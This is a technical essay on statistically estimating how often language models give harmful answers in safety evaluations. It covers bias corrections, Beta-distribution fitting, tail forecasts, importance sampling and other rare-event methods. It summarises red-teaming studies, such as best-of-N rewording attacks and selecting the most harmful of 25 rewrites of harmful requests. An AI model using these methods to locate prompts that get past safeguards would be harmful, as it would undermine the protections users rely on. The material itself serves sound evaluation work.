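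Thresholds have the same problem at higher levels. In the Beta example, with about 11,000 answers per prompt, only one prompt in 470 gives a nonzero correction. A level with 1,000 prompts would have about two such prompts on average, and roughly one run in eight would have none. In those runs, the evaluator would estimate the variance at that level as zero, assign it too few prompts and report an error bar that is too narrow. Xu and Wang identify these rare, large corrections as a weakness of standard multilevel sampling, but their remedy, preintegration, is not possible with text prompts.

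An evaluator can guard against this by using a larger pilot run to fix the number of prompts at each level in advance, and by reporting how many corrections were nonzero. If only a few are nonzero, the standard error is unreliable. If every answer in the evaluation is clean, the corrected and uncorrected estimates of the success rate or the exceedance share are both zero, and the evaluation gives only an upper limit of about $3/M$ on each prompt's harm rate.

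## The case for pooling information across prompts

An evaluator with 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts can estimate each prompt's harm probability only roughly, but knows quite precisely how many prompts gave zero, one, two or more harmful answers. Those counts limit how the harm probabilities can be distributed across the population of prompts. Pooling means estimating that distribution first, then calculating the risk figure from it.

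Tian, Kong and Valiant (2017) give an extreme example in *Learning Populations of Parameters*. Suppose many coins are each tossed twice, and a quarter land heads twice, a quarter land tails twice, and half land heads once and tails once. The average chance of heads must be about one half. If the coins differed much, matching pairs would outnumber mixed ones, so nearly every coin must be close to fair. Two tosses reveal almost nothing about a single coin, but the combined results show that even a coin that landed heads twice, whose own tosses give an estimated rate of 1, almost certainly has a true rate near 0.5.

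Pooling can make the estimate much more accurate. In the earlier Beta(1, 99) example, 0.62% of prompts have a harm probability above 0.05. With 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts, the share of prompts with an estimated rate above 0.05 averages 1.49%. If the evaluator knows that the harm probabilities follow a Beta distribution but not which one, they can fit its two parameters to the same counts and calculate the share from the fitted distribution. This estimate is almost unbiased, with a standard error of roughly 0.07 percentage points. The best plug-in design, also with a million answers, had a typical error of about 0.3 points.

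Pooling also corrects the estimated harm rates of flagged prompts. For prompts with more than 5 harmful answers in 100, the earlier formula $(h+1)/(M+100)$ lowers the average estimate from 6.9% to the true 4.0% without any fresh answers. The formula requires the population's parameters, which pooling supplies. All of this depends on knowing the family of curves in advance.

### What M answers per prompt can reveal

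The chance that a randomly drawn prompt gives $h$ harmful answers out of $M$ is

$$P(h)=\binom Mh\,\mathbb{E}\big[p^h(1-p)^{M-h}\big].$$

Multiplying out the bracket gives powers of $p$ up to $p^M$, so the distribution of the counts depends on the population only through its first $M$ moments, $\mathbb{E}\,p,\ \mathbb{E}\,p^2,\dots,\mathbb{E}\,p^M$. If two populations have the same first $M$ moments, we can't distinguish them from the counts, however many prompts we sample.

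Take two answers per prompt and compare the Beta(1, 99) population with one in which 49.5% of prompts are never harmful and all the others have $p(x)=0.0198$. Both have an average harm rate of 0.01 and an average $p^2$ of 0.000198, so they produce the same data. They differ a great deal in other ways:

| Risk figure | Beta(1, 99) | Two groups |
|---|---|---|
| Share of prompts above 0.05 | 0.62% | 0% |
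| Success rate at 100 attempts | 50% | 44% |
| Success rate at 10,000 attempts | 99% | 50.5% |

An evaluator who fits a Beta distribution to data from the two-group population would get the values in the first column. Testing more prompts would only make these wrong values look more certain.

### How well the spread can be estimated without assuming a shape

The usual measure of error for an estimated spread is the earth mover's distance. If each distribution is a pile of earth along the line from 0 to 1, the distance is the least work needed to turn one pile into the other, where work is the amount moved times how far it moves. Vinayak, Kong and colleagues (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters*, give the example of a population in which every rate is 0.5. An estimate that puts every rate at 0.45 is 0.05 away, while one that puts half the rates at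 0 and half at 1 is 0.5 away.

A histogram of the $\hat p(x)$ has a worst-case error of order $1/\sqrt M$, because each estimated rate is off by about that much and adding prompts does not reduce this error. Tian and colleagues do better by estimating the first $M$ moments, again using the unbiased estimate of $p^j$ from groups of $j$ answers. They then search numerically for a distribution on a fine grid whose moments match these estimates. The error is at most $\pi/M$ plus a term that shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$ but grows at least as fast as $3^M$, so the method works only while $M$ is at most of order $\log N$.

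No method can guarantee an average error below $1/(4M)$ for every population, however many prompts the evaluator tests. The proof uses two populations that share their first $M$ moments but lie at least $1/(2M)$ apart.

One test used data on 25,156 flights, each with at least 50 punctuality records. Given six or ten records per flight, the method closely recovered how the chance of leaving at least 15 minutes late varied between flights.

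Vinayak and colleagues study a more practical method, maximum likelihood, which picks the distribution on the interval from 0 to 1 that makes the observed counts most probable. Its error is of order $1/M$ when $M$ is at most of order $\log N$, and of order $1/\sqrt{M\log N}$ for larger $M$, up to about $N^{2/9}$. Both rates are the best possible, apart from constant factors.

That second rate is proven only for a narrow range, from roughly $\ln N$ to $N^{2/9}$ answers per prompt, or about 14 to 22 for a million prompts. They conjecture that it holds up to about $N^{2/3}$, or 10,000 answers per prompt. In this range, the error is smaller than the histogram's by a factor of order $\sqrt{\log N}$, which is about 3.7 for a million prompts if we ignore the constants.

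### Why this does not guarantee accuracy in the tail

A small earth mover's distance guarantees accurate averages only for functions that change slowly. If two populations are a distance $d$ apart, the average of any function whose slope never exceeds 1 differs between them by at most $d$. The exceedance share is the average of a function with a jump, so this bound does not apply to it. The success rate at $k$ has a slope of $k$ at $p=0$, so the error in its average could be up to $kd$.

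A small earth mover's distance constrains the largest rate even less. Raising the harm rate of one prompt in a thousand from 0.01 to 0.5 changes the distance by only about 0.0005, but it can make the largest rate fifty times as high.

For rare harm, the guarantee is weak even for the bulk of the population. With 100 answers per prompt, $\pi/M$ is 0.031. The Beta(1, 99) population is only 0.01 away from one in which no prompt is ever harmful, so an estimate of zero harm for every prompt would satisfy the bound. The guarantee is weak partly because the bound must cover rates anywhere between 0 and 1. If every rate were known to lie below 0.05, the construction behind the lower limit would give a limit a twentieth as large. But an evaluator who wants to know about the tail, or about many more attempts than they sampled, must assume something about the shape of the distribution of rates across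 prompts.

### Fitting a Beta distribution

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that harm probabilities follow a Beta distribution with unknown parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$. They study automated attacks that randomly reword a harmful request at each attempt, so $p(x)$ here is the chance that an attempt at request $x$ succeeds, averaged over both wordings and answers.

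Write $B(a,b)$ for the Beta function, $\int_0^1t^{a-1}(1-t)^{b-1}dt$. Averaging the binomial probability of $h$ successes over the Beta distribution gives the beta-binomial distribution:

$$P(h)=\binom Mh\frac{B(h+\alpha,\;M-h+\beta)}{B(\alpha,\beta)}.$$

If request $i$ has $h_i$ successes, the log-likelihood of the whole data set is, apart from a constant,

$$\ell(\alpha,\beta)=\sum_{i=1}^N\ln B(h_i+\alpha,\;M-h_i+\beta)-N\ln B(\alpha,\beta).$$

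A standard optimiser finds the values $\hat\alpha$ and $\hat\beta$ that maximise this likelihood. Fitting a Beta curve directly to the $\hat p(x)$ would be simpler, but it would count sampling noise as real differences between requests. The likelihood accounts for this noise and also works when requests have different numbers of attempts.

Under the fitted distribution, the success rate at $k$ is

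$$S(k)=1-\frac{B(\alpha,\beta+k)}{B(\alpha,\beta)}\ \approx\ 1-\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,k^{-\alpha}$$

for large $k$, where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function. The parameter $\alpha$ describes how densely requests crowd towards $p=0$. With $\alpha=1$, ten times as many attempts cut the share of requests that have never succeeded by a factor of ten. With $\alpha=0.4$, more requests have tiny rates and the same increase cuts that share only by a factor of 2.5.

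Their preferred forecast avoids $\hat\beta$ by starting from the measured success rate at $M$ attempts, $\hat S(M)$:

$$\hat S(k)=1-\big(1-\hat S(M)\big)\left(\frac Mk\right)^{\hat\alpha}.$$

They tested this anchored formula on 159 harmful requests, with three attack methods, two models and two judges. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the success rate at 1,000. Over the twelve combinations the average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the plug-in estimate. (Their introduction gives 1.25 for the first figure, but the twelve results average 1.66.)

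That is a big improvement, though ten of the twelve true rates were above 85%, which left limited room for error. Nine of the twelve forecasts were too low, by up to six percentage points, and underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates in a safety evaluation.

The method does not need very many attempts or requests. In Feng and colleagues' results, going from 50 to 200 attempts per request reduced the average error from 2.3 points to 1.3. Using only 40 of the 159 requests raised the average error from 1.7 to 2.9. In a simulation with $\alpha=0.4$ and $\beta=4$, 50 attempts per request estimated the parameters nearly as well as 1,000 did. Beyond 50 attempts, most of the uncertainty comes from which requests are in the sample.

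The anchored formula can be inaccurate when harm is rare, because it relies on $M$ and $k$ both being large compared with $\beta$. Feng and colleagues found that $\beta$ was usually below 2 for common attacks, but it is 99 in the Beta(1, 99) example. With $M=100$ and the exact values of $\alpha$ and $S(M)$, the formula predicts a success rate of 95.0% at 1,000 attempts, but the true rate is 91.0%. Their correction, which adds $\beta+(\alpha-1)/2$ to both $M$ and $k$, removes the error in this example, as does the exact expression with Beta functions. The plug-in estimate would average only 50%, because it assigns a harm rate of zero to every prompt with no harmful answers in 100.

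Their confidence interval for the anchored forecast accounts only for the uncertainty in $\hat\alpha$. It leaves out the noise in $\hat S(M)$ and the possibility that the spread is not a Beta distribution.

### Which prompts should get more answers

*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) uses the same likelihood to predict success at large $k$, both in solving problems and in breaking safeguards. It compares this method with the common practice of extending a straight line on a plot of success rate against number of attempts, with both on logarithmic scales.

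They object that the points on such a plot are not independent, because they all come from the same answers, and that some are much noisier than others. The line may also fit the curve at small $k$, where the data are, but not at large $k$, where the forecast is. Suppose the share of unsolved problems is $A/k^a+B/k^b$, with $A$ much larger than $B$ but $a$ larger than $b$. The first term then dominates at small $k$ and the second at large $k$.

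They also propose sampling unevenly, giving each new answer to the problem that looks hardest and, among equally hard ones, to the one with the fewest attempts. In a safety evaluation, the hardest prompts are the ones that rarely produce harm. The rule for finding the worst prompt does the opposite and drops the prompts that look safe. At large $k$, a prompt with a harm probability of 0.25 is almost certain to produce harm at least once, so measuring that probability more precisely adds little to the estimate. The estimate depends mainly on how many of the apparently safe prompts would eventually produce harm.

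For the plug-in estimate of the success rate at $k$, they show that with many answers the variance is smallest when the number of answers to prompt $i$ is proportional to

$$\sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)^{2k-1}}.$$

This rule assigns the most answers to prompts with $p_i=1/(2k)$. For $k=1{,}000$, a prompt with a harm probability of 0.0005 should get about 3,000 times as many answers as one at 0.01. Evaluators don't know the $p_i$ in advance, so the rule is a target for an adaptive scheme. It applies to the plug-in estimate, but Kazdan and colleagues only conjecture that the fitted Beta distribution benefits in the same way.

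Their evidence for uneven sampling comes mostly from simulated data, because they found it hard to isolate the benefit on their real datasets. The gain was large when one problem had a success probability of 0.0001 and the rest had probabilities between 0.1 and 0.3. In the simulations, uneven sampling was never much worse than even sampling.

Adaptive sampling biases $\hat p(x)$ for individual prompts, as the earlier stopping examples showed, but the likelihood remains valid. Given the observed verdicts, the rule for how many to collect only multiplies the likelihood by a factor that does not involve $\alpha$ or $\beta$.

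### Forecasting from the ten riskiest prompts

A Beta distribution fitted to every prompt is a poor basis for forecasting the worst one. Most prompts have low rates, and they determine the fitted curve in the upper tail too. Jones and colleagues instead fit only the top of the distribution. They convert each harm probability to a score

$$\psi=-\ln(-\ln p),$$

which rises from minus infinity to infinity as $p$ goes from 0 to 1. They assume that among high scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above $\psi$ falls along a straight line:

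$$\ln P(\text{score}>\psi)=b-a\psi.$$

They fit $a$ and $b$ by least squares to the ten highest scores in the evaluation set. The score that one prompt in $n$ exceeds is then $(\ln n+b)/a$. In terms of the harm probability $p_n$ that one prompt in $n$ exceeds,

$$\ln\frac1{p_n}=e^{-b/a}\,n^{-1/a}.$$

For example, suppose one prompt in 100 has a harm probability above 0.001 and one in 1,000 has one above 0.01. Then $\ln(1/p_n)$ falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6, as $n$ rises from 100 to 1,000. Each further tenfold increase in $n$ cuts the remaining value by a third, so one prompt in 10,000 has a harm probability above 0.05 and one in 100,000 has one above 0.13.

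The straight line comes from extreme value theory. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many random values follows one of three types of distribution, and one of these, the Gumbel, has a tail of this form. The theory does not guarantee that scores are of the Gumbel type. Jones and colleagues motivate that choice by analogy with the regular way a language model's errors shrink during training, and then test it.

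In their main experiments, language models wrote up to 100,000 prompts on each of a set of dangerous chemical and biological questions. The researchers mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which they could compute exactly from the model's output probabilities. From between 100 and 1,000 prompts, they forecast the largest probability among 10,000 to 90,000. As a baseline they fitted a bell curve to all the scores, which amounts to assuming that $-\ln p$ is log-normal. The table gives average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten:

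| Forecast | Fit to the top ten | Fit to all prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-prompt rate | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Exceedance share | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of any harmful answer when each prompt gets one | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50, but 72% of the worst-prompt forecasts were within a factor of ten, so the others must have missed by more than a thousandfold on average. The probabilities were mostly tiny, and the average absolute error was below 0.02. The tail fit underestimated the worst prompt in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the fit to all prompts. The tail fit tends to overestimate a little, and Jones and colleagues report that the overestimate grows with the length of the forecast.

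The ten highest scores are too few to estimate $1/a$ precisely, since even the best possible estimate from them has a standard error of about a third of its value. In the example above, changing $1/a$ by a third in either direction moves the forecast for one prompt in 100,000 from 0.13 to either 0.07 or 0.21.

The figure in the last row of the table doesn't need nested estimation, at least for random prompts. If the average harm rate is $\mu$, the chance of at least one harmful answer among $n$ new prompts, with one answer each, is $1-(1-\mu)^n$. The forecast can still help, because $\mu$ may depend mainly on prompts too rare to appear in the evaluation set.

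The researchers also forecast how often models would choose misaligned actions, such as seeking power, in multiple-choice questions under different system prompts. These probabilities were larger, and the forecasts were much more accurate. The tail fit had an average absolute error of 0.05 for the worst system prompt, compared with 0.12 for the fit to all system prompts.

### When the ten highest rates are themselves estimates

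Most evaluators have to estimate harm probabilities from sampled answers, and the ten highest $\hat p(x)$ are then partly selected by noise. The Beta(1, 99) example shows how this affects the forecast. Suppose the evaluator draws a line through the rates exceeded by one prompt in 100 and one in 1,000, and extends it to 10,000 prompts:

| Rate | True harm probabilities | Estimates from 100 answers |
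|---|---|---|
| Exceeded by one prompt in 100 | 4.5% | 6% |
| Exceeded by one prompt in 1,000 | 6.7% | 9% |
| Forecast for 10,000 prompts | 9.5% | 12.7% |
| Average of the largest among 10,000 | 9.4% | 13.1% |

The forecast is good in both columns. But an evaluator who works only with estimated rates would forecast 12.7%, measure about 13.1%, and conclude that the method is accurate, even though the worst prompt's true rate is about 9.4%. Noise inflates both the forecast and the measurement, so comparing them does not reveal the inflation.

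Jones and colleagues' smaller experiment, with 100 or 500 sampled answers per prompt, has this weakness. According to their appendix, they divided the same 10,000 prompts into evaluation and deployment sets. They took the highest estimated rate in the deployment set as the "actual" worst-prompt rate, and they don't describe sampling new answers to the prompt that produced it.

The forecasts were off by an average of 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5. (The main text gives this average absolute error as 0.172, but the appendix gives 0.12.) Using the highest rate in the evaluation set as the forecast gave an average error of 0.47, or a factor of three. When the highest rate was below 0.5 in the evaluation set but above 0.5 in the deployment set, the forecast exceeded 0.5 in 75% of cases.

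The effect of the shared noise depends on the size of the rates. At a harm probability of 0.5, an estimate from 100 answers has a standard error of 0.05, so noise could not account for most of a rise from well below 0.5 to well above it. These results are decent evidence that the method can identify in advance that some prompts will routinely produce harmful answers, but much weaker evidence for its forecasts of rates of a few percent, where noise can make up a large part of the measured maximum.

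A better check would be to draw 1,000 fresh answers for each of the ten prompts with the highest estimated harm rates in the evaluation set, and for the highest one in the deployment set. This would take only 11,000 more answers, compared with at least a million already drawn. As with any split sample, the fresh rates would somewhat underestimate the ten largest true rates. Running the forecast with both the original and the fresh rates would show how much it depends on the noise. Importance sampling could also provide more precise rates from the start.

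### Testing the assumed shape

The accuracy of the forecasts above depends on how well the fitted curve matches the true spread. Kazdan and colleagues note that when the true spread is not a Beta distribution, the fit converges to the Beta distribution that best matches the data, and the predicted success rate converges to that distribution's value. Adding prompts reduces the scatter in the forecasts but does not reduce the error from assuming the wrong distribution.

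The most recent evidence on shape comes from reasoning tests. Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, fit mixtures of one to four Beta distributions, adding a component only when it improves the fit enough to justify the extra parameters. They used 104 combinations of model and benchmark, with 80 recorded attempts per question. From five attempts, they predicted the chance that 60 attempts all succeed and the success rate averaged over every number of attempts up to 60.

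The mixture reduced the average error from the plug-in estimate's 12.9 points to 4.8 on one set of mathematics problems, from 14.8 to 6.6 on another, and from 13.7 to 1.4 on 3,600 graduate-level science questions. The direct unbiased estimate was more accurate than the mixture when the number of attempts sampled was at least the number being predicted.

A single Beta distribution was enough in every fit to the science questions with five attempts. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because five attempts determine only five moments, and a mixture of two Beta distributions already has five parameters. Success rates on exam questions may also be spread differently from harm rates in a safety-trained model.

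In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that the success rates of attacks on safety-trained models had two peaks. A single Beta distribution could not represent this shape, even with an added group of requests whose success rate was zero, and it did not match the success rate at 100 attempts even though they had fitted it to that rate.

An evaluator can check for this kind of failure by comparing the fitted curve with the direct, unbiased success rate at every $k$ up to $M$. The curve should come from the full fitted distribution rather than the anchored formula, which matches the measured rate at $M$ by construction. The distribution's predicted numbers of prompts with zero, one or two harmful answers should also be close to the observed numbers.

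Passing these checks still provides little evidence about much larger $k$. Suppose 200 of 1,000 prompts all have the same harm probability, either zero or 0.0001. With 100 answers per prompt, only about two of the 200 would produce a harmful answer if the probability were 0.0001. At 10,000 attempts per prompt, the overall success rate would differ by nearly 13 percentage points between the two cases. A fitted curve will still give a definite forecast, but with so few harmful answers from those prompts, the forecast depends mostly on which curve the evaluator chose.

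## The case for making harmful answers easier to sample

If a prompt has produced no harmful answers, the evaluator has too little data for a bias correction or a fitted curve to help much. With importance sampling, the evaluator draws answers from a related model that gives harmful answers more often, then weights each answer by how likely the tested model was to give it.

### Weighting answers from a related model

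For a given prompt, let $P(y)$ be the probability that the tested model gives answer $y$, and $Q(y)$ the probability that the related model does. The weight of an answer is $w(y)=P(y)/Q(y)$. Let $H(y)$ be 1 if the judge marks the answer as harmful and 0 otherwise. With $M$ answers drawn from the related model, the estimated harm probability is

$$\hat p=\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^M w(y_j)\,H(y_j).$$

Suppose the tested model has a harm probability of 0.0001. The related model answers harmfully half the time, and gives each harmful answer 5,000 times as often as the tested model would, so each harmful answer has a weight of 0.0002. About 250 of 500 answers sampled from the related model are harmful, so the estimate is about $250\times0.0002/500=0.0001$. Sampling 500 answers from the tested model instead would give an estimate of zero 95% of the time.

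The estimate for one prompt is unbiased because the related model's probabilities cancel:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\hat p=\sum_y Q(y)\,\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}\,H(y)=\sum_y P(y)\,H(y)=p(x).$$

For this to work, the related model must be able to give every harmful answer that the tested model can give. The evaluator also needs each answer's probability under both models, calculated by multiplying the probabilities of its successive tokens.

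### What governs the variance

Let $r$ be the share of the related model's answers that are harmful, and let $c$ be the standard deviation of the weights among those harmful answers, divided by their mean. The variance relative to the squared harm probability is then

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}\hat p}{p^2}=\frac{\kappa}{M},\qquad \kappa=\frac{1+c^2}{r}-1.$$

For plain sampling, $r=p$ and $c=0$, so $\kappa$ is about $1/p$. In the example above, $r=0.5$ and all the weights are equal, so $\kappa=1$ and 500 answers give a relative standard error of 4.5%. Plain sampling would need about five million answers for the same precision.

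A more harmful related model is not always better, because although it raises $r$, its answers resemble the tested model's less, which makes the weights more uneven and raises $c$. Angell and colleagues altered each tested model internally so that it refused less often, and chose the version they expected to give the lowest variance. That version had a lower error than the alternatives for all the models they compared.

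Long answers make the weights more uneven, because the logarithm of a weight is a sum with one term per token. Suppose these terms are independent, with a standard deviation of 0.1 each. Over 400 tokens, the logarithm of the weight has a standard deviation of 2, and $1+c^2$ is about 55. With $r=0.5$, 500 answers would then give a relative standard error of about 47%, which is manageable. Over 1,600 tokens, the standard deviation is 4 and $1+c^2$ is about nine million. Half of the expected total then comes from one harmful answer in 32,000, so an estimate from 500 answers is unbiased but nearly always far too low. Angell and colleagues propose an extension to conversations with several turns, which would have the same problem because the weights of the turns multiply.

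### Agreement with plain sampling

Angell and colleagues compared importance sampling with plain sampling, using 10,000 plain answers to each of the 313 harmful requests described earlier. With importance sampling, they matched the plain estimates using 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and they report estimating harm probabilities of around 0.0001 from 500 answers.

They also measured sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making up facts) on 20 questions for each trait. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size. The gain was larger for sycophancy, the rarer trait. This fits the formula, because $\kappa$ for plain sampling grows as harm becomes rarer.

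For very rare harm, the plain estimates are too noisy to serve as a reference. A prompt with $p(x)=0.0001$ yields one harmful answer in 10,000 on average, so a reference estimate from 10,000 answers has a relative standard error of 100%. Matching that precision with 500 importance-sampled answers takes one-twentieth as many answers, but still gives only the order of magnitude of $p(x)$. The importance-sampling estimate may be much more precise, but we can't tell from this comparison.

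Angell and colleagues acknowledge that the reference is less reliable at low rates. They also exclude prompts whose reference is zero, which biases the comparison. At $p(x)=0.0001$, this removes 37% of prompts, and the reference for the rest averages 0.00016. At $p(x)=0.00001$, it removes 90%, and the reference for the rest averages about ten times the true rate, so an accurate importance-sampling estimate would look about ten times too low.

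They raise any estimate below 0.000001 to that value, since zero has no logarithm. With 100 plain answers to a prompt whose harm probability is 0.001, the estimate is zero 90% of the time, and raising it to the minimum makes it a thousandfold underestimate. A higher minimum would reduce this error and make the advantage over plain sampling look smaller.

A larger reference sample for a few prompts would be a stronger test. Sampling a million plain answers to each of ten prompts would cost $840 at the earlier price of $84 per million answers, and would measure a rate of 0.0001 to within about 10%. One of the published estimates for Phi-4 is $5\times10^{-12}$, which is too small for any feasible amount of plain sampling to confirm.

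### The largest of many weighted estimates

Importance sampling reduces the inner noise, but the estimation is still nested, so the largest of many weighted estimates is still too high on average, by an amount that depends on the weights.

If 1,000 prompts all have $p(x)=0.0001$ and each gets 500 answers, the largest estimate is only about 14% too high when all harmful answers have equal weights and $r=0.5$.

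Now suppose that half of the tested model's harmful answers are dangerous instructions and half are leaks of private data. The related model gives dangerous instructions in half of its answers but leaks data no more often than the tested model does. An instruction has a weight of 0.0001 and a leak has a weight of 1. For 97.5% of prompts, the 500 answers contain no leak, and the estimate is about 0.00005, half the true rate. Each leak adds $1/500$, or 0.002, to a prompt's estimate. About 25 of the 1,000 prompts have at least one leak, and the largest estimate comes from one of these prompts.

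| Method, with 500 answers per prompt | Usual estimate for one prompt | Average of the largest among 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling, equal weights | 0.0001 | 0.00011 |
| Importance sampling, leaks not made more common | 0.00005 | 0.0026 |
| Plain sampling | 0 | 0.0034 |

The evaluator could not tell from the error bars that a sample is missing leaks. When a prompt's sample contains no leak, the estimated standard error is about 4.5% of the estimate, because all the harmful answers in the sample have the same small weight. A common check, that the weights of all answers, including harmless ones, average about 1, would not reveal the problem either. An average well below 1 suggests that some large weights are missing, but the leaks account for only 0.00005 of that average.

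Mistakes by the judge can have the same effect. Harmless answers have an average weight of about 2 in this example, because the related model gives them half as often as the tested model does. If the judge wrongly marks one as harmful, the error adds about 0.004 to that prompt's estimate, which is forty times the true rate. If the judge does this for one in 10,000 harmless answers, about 25 errors would occur across the 1,000 prompts. Someone should read the answers with the largest weights before reporting a worst-prompt rate.

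The exceedance share benefits more reliably. Gordy and Juneja's bias formula depends on the variance of a single inner draw, which is now $\kappa p^2$ instead of $p(1-p)$. Suppose $\kappa$ is the same for all prompts near the threshold and the share above $\tau$ falls as the power law $\tau^{-a}$. The relative bias is then about

$$\frac{\kappa\,a(a-1)}{2M},$$

compared with $a^2/(2M\tau)$ for plain sampling. The threshold no longer appears, so rarer harm requires more answers only if it also raises $\kappa$. A twentyfold saving at $p=0.0001$ corresponds to $\kappa=500$. With $a=2$, a relative bias of 10% then requires 5,000 answers per prompt, compared with 200,000 for plain sampling at $\tau=0.0001$. Very uneven weights can, however, violate the theorem's condition on heavy tails.

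### The most harmful of 25 rewrites

Angell and colleagues asked xAI's Grok-3 to reword each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways, without adding jailbreaking tricks. They estimated every version's harm probability by importance sampling and picked the rewrite with the highest estimate for each request. That estimate is biased upward because it is the largest of 25.

They then drew fresh plain answers to the selected rewrites. For 100 of the requests, they sampled 100 answers to the original and 100 to the selected rewrite, and counted the requests that yielded at least one harmful answer:

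| Model | Original wording | Selected rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |

This is sample splitting. Importance sampling selects the rewrite and plain sampling measures its harm rate, so selection noise can't explain the increase. If anything, the right-hand column understates how often the worst rewrite would succeed. Importance sampling suits the selection step because it can rank versions that are too safe for plain sampling to compare, and plain sampling works well for measurement once the harm rate is high.

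As a second check, Angell and colleagues compared the selected rewrites' importance-sampling estimates with the share of harmful answers among 200 fresh ones. The two agreed, but they left out estimates of zero. If that excluded rewrites with no harmful answers among the 200, the check is weak at low rates. A rewrite with a true rate of 0.001 would drop out 82% of the time. The rest of the time, its measured rate would be at least 0.005, so an importance-sampling estimate five times too high would look correct.

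### What the forecast for unseen requests was tested on

Angell and colleagues used the same rewrites to test forecasts of the worst of many new prompts, as described earlier. They put a random 30% of the rewrites in an evaluation set, treated the rest as unseen, and estimated the harm probabilities in both sets by importance sampling.

Two random parts of the same list of numbers have similar distributions, so the forecast would have matched the unseen set even if every harm estimate had been a random number.

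The unseen rewrites were also not very new, because their requests probably all had other rewrites in the evaluation set. Each request had 25 rewrites, with seven or eight on average in the evaluation set and the rest in the unseen set. The chance that any of the 309 requests had none in the evaluation set is about 4%. A harder test would keep all the rewrites of a request on the same side of the split, then sample new plain answers to the unseen prompts with the highest estimates. A few hundred answers to each prompt would be enough for a threshold of 0.1.

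Angell and colleagues also suggest using their estimates in the extreme-value forecasts of Jones and colleagues, which could benefit from more precise rates for the ten riskiest prompts.

### Extrapolating along a path between two models

Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, also use a less safe variant of the tested model, but they extrapolate instead of weighting. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Logit path extrapolation blends the two models' scores at each token:

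$$\text{score}_\alpha=\alpha\cdot\text{score}_{\text{tested}}+(1-\alpha)\cdot\text{score}_{\text{less safe}}.$$

At $\alpha=0$ the answers come from the less safe variant, and at $\alpha=1$ they come from the tested model. In between, harm is rarer than in the variant and more common than in the tested model. Pernice and Aranguri found that once the harm rate is below about one half, its logarithm falls roughly linearly as $\alpha$ rises.

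The procedure starts at $\alpha=0.95$ and moves down in steps of 0.05, drawing ten answers at each step, until at least half are harmful. It then moves back towards 1, drawing between 13 and 100 answers per step, and stops at the first step with no harmful answers. Finally, it fits a straight line to the logarithms of the measured rates and extends it to $\alpha=1$ to forecast the rate there.

For example, if the harm rate is 0.4 at $\alpha=0.5$ and 0.04 at $\alpha=0.7$, it falls tenfold for every increase of 0.2 in $\alpha$. The forecast for the tested model is then about 0.0013.

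They tested the method on Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, with 200 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark. They kept the requests that yielded no harmful answers in 100 attempts and divided them by whether 100,000 attempts yielded any. They scored the estimates by AUROC, the chance that a random request from the group that yielded some harmful answers gets a higher estimate than a random request from the other group. Their method reached the same AUROC as plain sampling with up to 30 times fewer answers.

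They simulated plain sampling by drawing each result from the harm rate recorded in the same 100,000 answers that defined the groups. A prompt with no harmful answers among them therefore always scored zero, which favours plain sampling, so the thirtyfold saving may be an underestimate. The saving applies only to ranking, however. Multiplying every estimate by 1,000 would leave the AUROC unchanged but make the worst-prompt rate and the exceedance share badly wrong. A good ranking is enough to choose which prompts to measure again, but not to report their rates.

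How accurate the rates are depends on the straight line, an unproven empirical pattern that Pernice and Aranguri say may fail in other settings. In the example, the harm rate at $\alpha=0.85$ is 0.007, so a sample of 100 answers contains no harmful ones about half the time, and the measurements usually end near there. If the true rate fell twice as steeply beyond that point, it would reach about 0.0002 at $\alpha=1$, and the forecast would be nearly six times too high.

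The stopping rule adds a bias even if the line is perfectly straight. In the example, the harm rate at $\alpha=0.9$ is 0.004, so two times in three, a sample of 100 answers contains no harm and that step is left out of the fit. When the sample does contain harm, the measured rate averages 0.012, three times the true rate, which flattens the line and raises the forecast.

Their method also beat importance sampling, but the version they tested sampled from the less safe variant unmodified. Angell and colleagues had chosen their related model to reduce variance, so the result doesn't show which method is better at its best.

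Pernice and Aranguri suggest applying the path to a whole evaluation. An evaluator could run an entire red-teaming procedure many times on each blended model, record whether each run finds any harm, and extrapolate the share of runs that do. Estimating this share would avoid nesting, because each run gives a single yes-or-no result. But it would require many complete runs at each step, and the straight line would need to hold for the whole procedure.

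### Markov chain sampling

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, adapt a method from statistical physics that needs no second model. They give each answer a score $\phi(y)$ and sample from a tilted distribution that favours extreme scores:

$$P_\lambda(y)\propto P(y)\,e^{-\lambda\phi(y)}.$$

The researchers can't sample from this distribution directly, so they use a Markov chain, a sequence in which each answer is a modification of the last. At each step, they cut the current answer $y$ at a random point and have the tested model generate a new ending. They accept the new answer $y'$ with probability $\min\big(1,e^{-\lambda(\phi(y')-\phi(y))}\big)$, and otherwise keep $y$. The tested model's probabilities cancel out of this rule because the same model generated the new ending. The researchers then increase the size of $\lambda$ in stages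 and combine the samples from all the stages, with weights that undo the tilt.

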